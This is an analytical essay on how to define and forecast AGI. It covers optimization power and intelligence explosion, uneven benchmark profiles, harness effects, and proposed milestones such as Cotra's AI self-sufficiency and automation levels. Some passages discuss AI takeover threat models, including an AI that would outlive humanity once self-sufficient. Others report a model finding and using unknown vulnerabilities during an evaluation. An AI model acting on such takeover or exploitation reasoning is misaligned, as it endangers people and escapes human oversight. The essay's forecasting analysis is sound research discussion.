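At k = 0.5 the total is 2 units, and at k = 0.9 it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit until something outside the model stops it. Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios: a "fizzle" when k is below 1, "combustion" when k is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" when k is well above 1 and each round is fast. In combustion, economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work, perhaps until the economy doubles in a month to a year instead of roughly fifteen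 years.

The speed of each round matters as much as k. The first nuclear reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same k but without depending on the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a forecaster who knew that k for AI was above 1 would know that growth could sustain itself, but not whether the growth would take days or decades.

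Yudkowsky admits that no one can measure much of this. He says that his definition of intelligence, devised for other purposes, might not suit the study of an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of the target that a search hits corresponds poorly to most of what history records. The evidence he discusses is in other units, such as chess ratings, brain volumes, transistor counts and years of evolution. He notes that exponentially more computing power produces only a steady rise in a chess program's rating, which sounds like a fizzle. But the evolution of human ancestors does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each improvement, which sounds more like an explosion. He also admits that his line from fizzle to explosion "compresses several different dimensions of potentially independent variance". He forecasts the shape of the growth rather than a year, which is what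 the Metaculus questions ask for, and he lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably can't.

### Should forecasters trust a new abstraction?

Hanson's main complaint was that optimization power had no track record. Anyone can invent a concept, he argued, so new ones should be tested on familiar cases where the answers are known. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in a post that Yudkowsky quotes. Hanson preferred concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He used them to group animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four sudden accelerations in growth. He estimated from their pattern that the next one would leave the economy doubling every week to month.

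Hanson and Yudkowsky record that Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's "new untested" theory against history. Hanson reasoned that if changes to the optimizer are what matter, the largest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that, of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted the second group and none fitted the first. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and their writing did little to improve crops. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into him, and said he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change in the optimizer to speed things up if past ones had not. Yudkowsky replied by describing how farming had indirectly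 led to cities and writing, which did not really answer Hanson's fair question.

Yudkowsky's better reply to the charge of novelty was that familiar concepts also carry assumptions, and that putting farming and self-improving AI in one category assumes most of the conclusion. Others who claim to rely on history choose different categories and get different answers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An online commenter preferred the category "beliefs in coming of a new world", which has a success rate of zero.

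The 2013 paper adds an argument from economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that a well-documented trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the US central bank tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Even a well-documented trend can fail when its causes change. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, which describes what human engineers achieved at human speed. A mind running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he argues that it would be strange if such minds still took 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip.

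This is a strong argument against extending the old trend unchanged, but it does not establish what the new trend would be. Yudkowsky conceded that he could make only vague, qualitative predictions, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The argument about faster engineers also requires only a claim about how fast chip designers think, not a measure of optimization power in bits. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the case for the unit more than the idea that AI could accelerate its own development. He repeated the objection in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk and recommends checking each concept against examples and overlapping concepts.

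### A scale with no mark for AGI

The formula for optimization power doesn't set the number of bits that would count as AGI. A small child could get a perfect score of 20 bits in the switch game, but a car design that scored only 20 bits would be useless. Matching human performance therefore takes a different number of bits in each domain. To turn optimization power into a forecasting question, someone would have to choose the domains, a baseline for each, a resource limit and a passing score, which are the same choices that make AGI hard to define.

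The value k = 1 looks like a natural threshold for returns on improvement, since growth behaves differently on either side of it, but AI could match people without reaching it. In the "fizzle" that Yudkowsky describes, engineers can build AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, which would count as AGI by almost any definition. But the machines cost more than they are worth, a million of them accomplish little more than one, and life goes on much as before.

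Yudkowsky did not regard human level as an important mark either. He strongly disagreed with Kurzweil's method of charting computers' processing power and dating the arrival of AI to the point where it matched the brain's. He thought a system should be judged by what it could bring about. If a machine could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy, it would matter little whether anyone called the machine intelligent.

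## The case that one number hides the structure of capability

Yudkowsky wanted to judge machines by what they could bring about, and a total score can be a poor guide to that because two systems with the same total may be good at different things. Most of what people hope for or fear from AI depends on a particular ability, or on a few that have to work together.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the AGI Score, also list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out attacks on power grids or financial systems, and "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without people. A system could be any of these and still score zero on musical judgement, which counts towards the AGI Score. The combination of abilities matters too, because a system that could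 design a pathogen perfectly but could not get it made would average 50% across the two abilities and produce no pathogen by itself.

### One model's profile

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on dozens of tests. The scores below come from that announcement, except Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which the test's maker measured with its standard software.

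| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate office work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
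| LifeSciBench | Work on problems in the life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | (combines many tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra's scores are uneven, with nearly full marks in mathematics and less than half in office automation. Percentages on different tests don't share a unit, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. But few people could solve even one problem at this level of FrontierMath, while automating office work is an ordinary skilled job, so compared with people, Astra is probably even more uneven than the table suggests.

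The last row barely changes, although Astra did better on every test above it, because its gains and losses on the tests behind the index almost cancelled out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives those results. On Artificial Analysis' own tests, Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and its long office projects improved. But it did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

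The index rose by only 0.3 points, yet OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. During one evaluation, the model found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The index can also misrank models on a particular risk. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on it, well above Astra, but only 30.4% on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, where Astra scored 42.4%.

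These figures are slightly uncertain. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five of its published metrics after launch, and OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Variation of that size could easily explain the difference on LifeSciBench, but not the jump from 18% to 41% on AutomationBench.

### Two scores for one model on one test

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to explore a series of unfamiliar games, working out the goal and how each game behaves. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two sets of supporting software, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

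This software, called a harness, controls which tools a model can use and what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including "none". With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

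Most of the apparent difficulty in learning new games was therefore difficulty in retaining earlier work, and it would have been wrong to attribute the lower score to weak reasoning. This complicates the case for replacing a total score with a profile of abilities, because a test rarely isolates one ability, and a single weakness can lower scores that seem to measure something else.

It is also unclear whether a score belongs to the model alone or to the whole system, including its built-in tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and users never use the bare model. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can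 search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. ARC Prize publishes both scores, though it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

Leading models have since closed the gap. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in November 2026 all scored above 97%. Other models still score very unevenly, even within this one family of tests, which includes the earlier, non-interactive ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

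| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

These models look interchangeable on the first two tests. The list doesn't include the harness each model used, and Astra's results show that the harness could explain much of the gap on the third test. The practical difference for someone choosing between the two products would be the same whatever the cause.

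### Ten scores and their average

Hendrycks and colleagues publish the ten scores that add up to their AGI Score, so their results show more of the structure of capability than the total alone would.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
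| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer model.

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all. If those three stayed where they were while the other seven abilities reached full marks, the total would stop at 77. A forecaster who had only the totals couldn't see this, and might well assume the same pace would continue and predict a score of 100 in about three more years.

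Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the profile with it. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia.

The total also has a ceiling. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the earlier best bound of 240. This result would not raise Astra's AGI Score, because even GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

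The scores for the ten abilities hide structure too. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning is the sum of full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's mental states, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati recalculated the reasoning score with a geometric mean that keeps the original weights, and it fell from 70% to 19%. Abilities could be split much further, and how far is worth going depends on the decision being made. The zero for adaptation should matter to an employer who wants a system to learn an office's habits from corrections, but probably not to one who wants it to plan travel.

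### How the averaging rule decides who has crossed

An uneven system scores 90, 90 and 30 on three abilities, and an even system scores 70 on each. The threshold for AGI is 65.

| Rule for combining the scores | Uneven system | Even system | Past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | Both |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 70 | Even system only |
| Minimum | 30 | 70 | Even system only |

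The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, here ∛(90 × 90 × 30) ≈ 62.4.

The choice of rule, like the choice of weights, affects the date at which a system crosses the threshold. Suppose the uneven system's weak ability improves by 10 points a year and nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean is already above 65. The geometric mean reaches 65 in less than five months, when the weak ability gets to about 34, and the minimum takes three and a half years.

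The right rule for combining ability scores into one number depends on how a job uses the abilities. Suppose an uneven system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three abilities, and an even system scores 0.7 on all three. If each score is the chance of completing one step of a job, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the uneven system finishes a job that needs all three abilities 24% of the time and the even system 34% of the time. If a job needs only the first two, the uneven system succeeds 81% of the time and the even system 49%. The systems have the same average score, but each is better at one of the jobs. For a danger that needs only one ability, such as writing malicious software, only the score for that ability matters.

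Fourati prefers the stricter rules because he takes general intelligence to mean having no critical weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power, which is an argument for taking the minimum, but they use an arithmetic mean. Fourati also says that no single number, including the one he proposes, can fully capture general intelligence.

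### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind first tried to preserve some structure in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates a system separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

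*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. Labelling performance and generality separately avoids having to rank AlphaGo against a chatbot that is less skilled but more general.

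But two labels are still very few. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five levels of generality instead. A system with uneven abilities is also hard to place at a single performance level. Astra might be a Virtuoso in mathematics but well below that level in office automation, so its overall level would depend on which tasks make up "most tasks".

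The framework by Burnell and colleagues, which came out in March 2026, drops the overall level and keeps the profile. It has ten faculties, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues don't score separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). An evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have kept private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training.
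2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues don't compute a total score, but when they interpret the profiles they in effect apply the minimum rule, which judges a system by its lowest score, with the threshold at the human median. They say that a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

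Requiring a system to be above the human median on all ten faculties is stricter than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would pass. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the share must be larger, but plenty of capable adults would still fail because of a poor memory or a weak grasp of social situations. A system that passed would be more evenly capable than the typical person in the sample.

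So far, the framework's only profiles are of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the blog post that announced the framework, also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Measuring everything against people

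All these schemes use human abilities as the reference. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis points out that this is only one frame of reference. If bats drew up the list of essential abilities, it would include biosonar, the ability to find their way by listening to echoes. Every human would score zero on it, and human abilities might look jagged as a result.

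Burnell and colleagues accept a version of this. They note that some AI systems already have abilities humans lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, or generating images directly. Their framework does not yet cover such abilities. A profile based on human faculties is well suited to testing whether AI can replace people at what they do, but it could miss a danger that comes from an ability people don't have.

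The bat example also weakens one of the critics' claims. If unevenness depends on who wrote the list, then jaggedness is a mismatch between two kinds of system rather than a defect peculiar to AI, and it could persist indefinitely even if AI became far more powerful.

### Patches and workarounds

A defender of single scores can reply that weaknesses often don't last. Developers look for the lowest scores and raise them, and users work around the remaining weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July 2026 by changing two settings so that the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.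 Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built later, TNW reports.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and distrust them. One example is using a very long context window, the text a model can take in at once, as a substitute for long-term memory. They argue that this is expensive and fails on projects that need weeks of accumulated experience. The objection about cost doesn't hold for ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and about $26,000 with the standard harness. The objection about long projects is harder to dismiss because the games are too short to test it. OpenAI has started to work on this problem too, by letting Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows in Codex, its coding tool.

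A workaround can also come from a different system. AGI Society observes that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and checked the proof. AGI Society argues that abilities spread over several systems do not all belong to Astra. That is right if the question is whether Astra is AGI. But for someone worried about the misuse of AI, what a person could assemble from all the available systems matters more.

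Patching makes jaggedness less permanent, but it doesn't make a total score more informative. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that improved only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean of its scores would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 54%. If a single fix can let a system use abilities it already had, a forecaster needs to know which weakness is holding the system back and how hard it would be to fix, and a total score doesn't show either.

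### What a rough summary is good for

The other reply is that a summary can leave things out and still be useful. Lewis, who is otherwise scathing about attempts to put capability on a scale, grants that one axis can preserve rough order. He gives the example of football ability, which is a mixture of speed, ball control, vision and much else that varies with context. It has no natural unit, yet everyone can agree that Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than an average child in a playground.

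A single score works for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead however they are weighted. Scores on different AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, which makes such clear cases more common.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, relies on this kind of rough order. It uses Legg and Hutter's continuous measure of intelligence but does not mark the starting point of AGI, on the grounds that an intuitive description is enough if AGI and superintelligence are far apart.

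That is reasonable for a broad comparison, but a single-threshold forecast has to settle exactly when a system first crosses a line.

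## The case for replacing AGI with other milestones, or with none

Some critics think forecasters should stop using AGI as a milestone. They fall into two groups, which are easy to confuse because they give the same advice. One group denies that AI's effects on the world change abruptly at any level of capability. The other thinks some capability thresholds matter a great deal, but that AGI is a poor one to use.

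### Why declaring AGI might change nothing

In May 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone. Some prominent commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 AGI when it was released that April, and the usual sceptical reply was that nobody agrees on what AGI means. Narayanan and Kapoor argued instead that if AGI is so momentous, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

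Their contrast is with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could mistake the explosion for anything else, and the bomb's use changed the war and then world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property, for these reasons:

1. AI affects the economy only when people use it, and use spreads slowly. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread.
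2. Capability is different from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is how much it can change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. So no level of capability takes control away from people by itself.
3. No definition of AGI can show, on the day of a system's release, that the system will have large effects. A definition based on impact describes the world rather than the system. For example, AI can't replace medical researchers while people refuse to let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings refer to things that nobody can observe well, and developers can raise benchmark scores without making a system more useful.

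They conclude that a declaration of AGI wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. A business would still have to test whether AI improves a particular process. A government that launched a "Manhattan Project for AGI" couldn't tell when it had succeeded. A lead of a few months over China would matter little if the benefits took decades to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued at greater length that AI would spread slowly in their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

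In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, though their current position is easy to mistake for doubt about AI itself. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to sweep aside every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, and clinical trials would then hold up cures. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster. In November 2026 the three announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society.

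They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat these tests regularly to get early warning of such automation. Since they want early warning, they evidently think it could matter before the rest of the economy has adapted, so they disagree with the other camp less than it seems.

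### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues argue that making AGI the field's main goal damages research, and list six "traps" that this goal makes worse.

- People who share the word "AGI" believe they share a goal when they don't.
- Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Definitions of intelligence pass for purely technical, although they contain judgements about which abilities are worth having.
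- Luck and incentives select goals that have little merit, such as the top score on a popular benchmark.
- The promise of a general tool lets researchers put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning.
- The field leaves out disciplines and communities that should help to set its goals.

In a well-known precedent for the fourth trap, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Having many goals reduces the harm from choosing one badly, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", though this is at least as vague as AGI.

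A forecaster could accept all of this, agree that no company should aim at AGI, and still have as much reason as anyone to ask when the companies that do aim at it will succeed. The trap that does affect forecasting is the false belief that everyone means the same event by "AGI".

### Research that doesn't wait for diffusion

The argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for hospitals, schools and courts. It is weaker for AI research, which happens inside a handful of companies that already use their own models and don't have to persuade customers first. If AI sped up that research enough, capability could increase sharply while everyone else was still learning to use the previous generation of models.

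METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

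Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply in 2025. They said that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the cost of computing, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. They added that they could be wrong, in which case self-improving AI might have some sudden effects.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, makes the point about data more precise by splitting a researcher's judgement into two skills. One is picking improvements that still work when a small experiment is repeated at full scale. A company can check that by running the large experiment, so AI can learn it quickly. The other is telling whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to check. The post also cites an argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI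 throughout the economy. If so, AI research would have to wait for diffusion after all.

In ronbodkin's model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the same fast rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. The one-sixth figure is an assumption, and a slower rate would mean a longer delay, but the delay in this model is 20 months, while the argument from diffusion depends on a delay of decades.

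Forecasters disagree about whether such a break is coming. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but even a 20% chance is too high to plan as though no capability threshold mattered.

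None of this makes AGI a good target. The possible break is the automation of AI research, and as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, AGI could exist long before AI can improve itself, or long after. Their objection to AGI therefore holds even if their broader claim about thresholds is wrong.

### What a better target needs

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has worked on AI forecasting, suggests that a good target should track something people care about, be easy to forecast, and ideally be simple or concrete. He suggests more tentatively that it should depend only on the AI, not on other facts about the world.

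He thinks the usual terms fall short of these standards. AGI is vague, and it emphasizes generality when people mostly care about how capable a system is. HLMI, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, is clearer but will arrive after the events that people need to prepare for. Transformative AI is ambiguous in a less obvious way. Suppose one year's AI would take ten years to transform the economy, and the next year's AI would take only one. The later system would set off the transition, but the earlier one was already capable of it, so it is unclear which of them is transformative AI.

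Stein-Perlman doesn't claim to have found a target that meets all his criteria. He suggests that for some purposes it would be more useful to forecast several lesser capabilities, along with their order of arrival and the gaps between them.

Toner proposes something similar. She thinks people use "AGI" for two purposes: to say that AI still has a long way to go, and to predict that at some point everything will change. For the first purpose, people could instead say "far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence". (One reader replied that the meaning of "superintelligence" has also started to drift.) For the second, she wants people to name the milestone they think will cause the change, and she offers four possible milestones.

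| Milestone | What it could lead to |
|---|---|
| AI does all AI research and development | An intelligence explosion |
| AI adapts as well as people do | Massive, permanent job losses |
| AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI that could dispense with people |
| AI is conscious, or deserves moral consideration for another reason | A duty to treat AI very differently |

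These events could be many years apart, and some may never happen. An AI that ran every laboratory might still be very bad at repairing a power station. The last milestone isn't a level of ability, so no capability score could show when AI had reached it. It also does badly on Stein-Perlman's second and third criteria, and it fails the clairvoyance test because nobody has settled what counts as conscious.

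### An AI population without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the milestone in the third row after an argument over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. They would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build the robots that do all this. They would also need to invent new technology as resources ran short.

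Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world. The self-sufficiency milestone is directly relevant because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose electricity and stop running. The milestone is also vivid, whereas Cotra thinks phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them very differently.

Cotra deliberately departs from Stein-Perlman's fourth suggestion. An AI able to run a chip factory might still not be self-sufficient, because nobody had put it in charge of one. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, with barriers adding a couple of years at most. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future of AI, and the forecast makes that disagreement visible.

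In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving.

Lee's reasons are mostly about robots. Six years earlier he had reported on small delivery robots that seemed about to become common on pavements, but they still haven't. He thinks that no good humanoid prototype exists, and that going from one to the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots required would take 10 to 20 years. Robot hands are clumsy, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week for repairs isn't worth buying. He also doubts that textbooks contain enough knowledge. He says that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and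 left the machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra replies that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, much as self-driving cars were. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because it would be profitable. She also expects future AI to be better at working things out by trial and error. Very capable AI might make humanoid robots unnecessary by developing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

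Cotra's and Lee's medians are 40 years apart, but they are forecasting the same event, and they can trace the gap to a disagreement about whether today's humanoid robots are good enough for a trend in their production to be meaningful. Lee thinks a weaker milestone, in which AI runs a society and directs people through cameras and earpieces, could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra expects weaker milestones of this kind to be more directly relevant to policy.

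### Three levels of automation

Three months later, Cotra (2026) divided the path to self-sufficiency into stages. *Six milestones for AI automation* asks how a field's output would change if all the people stopped working, or if all the machines did. Let Y be output when both work, P output when only people work, and M output when only machines work.

- Adequacy is the point at which M first rises above zero, so machines can just about make progress by themselves.
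- Parity is the point at which M exceeds P, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which M exceeds Y, so output would increase if the people left.

Farming shows how machines can be essential without being adequate. Cotra guesses that giving up farm machinery would cut harvests by well over 90%, but without people the machines would stand idle and harvests would fall to zero. The farming row in the table below follows her estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

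| | People and machines (Y) | People only (P) | Machines only (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100 | under 10 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 10 | 102 |

Computers have already reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a computer can draw against another computer by always accepting the machine's advice, but then the person adds expense without improving the play.

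Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories, power and everything else needed to build and run AI. That gives six milestones. In April 2026 she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had already happened. Her median date for research parity was early 2030, and she expected supremacy within another year. Her median for production parity was mid-2032.

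Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives slightly later medians for similar parity milestones: early 2031 for research, and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers the ability to win wars. These forecasts are from the spring. In November, after METR's estimate for Anthropic, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so her April dates for AI research may well be out of date.

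Redwood Research warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's overstates the time between them. Suppose milestone A takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40% probability, and that B then takes one or ten further years with the same probabilities, independently. The median date for A is year 1. B arrives in year 2 only 36% of the time, so its median is year 11. The medians are ten years apart, although the median wait between the two events is one year. In Redwood's own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, while the expected wait, if parity comes before 2035, is about 1.75 years.

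### Whether the new milestones blur too

Cotra's milestones track something important, but it is unclear who could tell when AI had reached them. She admits that adequacy will be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI that was barely able to do it. The definition of parity depends on an experiment that no company is likely to run. Even someone who knew everything that had happened couldn't know what would have happened if Anthropic had dismissed its researchers. Self-sufficiency is even harder to test directly, because the test requires everyone to be dead. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots and AI do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the last few human workers are.

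The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary as well. Cotra once defined full automation of AI research as the point at which a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, and called that number "pretty arbitrary". Redwood Research uses a cut-off of about 5%.

Anthropic has already applied a threshold based on a measurable rate. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a threshold that requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and requires that research automation plausibly explain the increase. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold,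 based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

That is an excellent result compared with AGI, because the public disagreement was over days. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values well above and below the required factor of two, so it didn't settle whether the threshold had been met. The threshold also included the words "or expect", which meant Anthropic could meet it by changing its own forecast, so anyone predicting the date would have had to predict the company's opinion as well as its technology.

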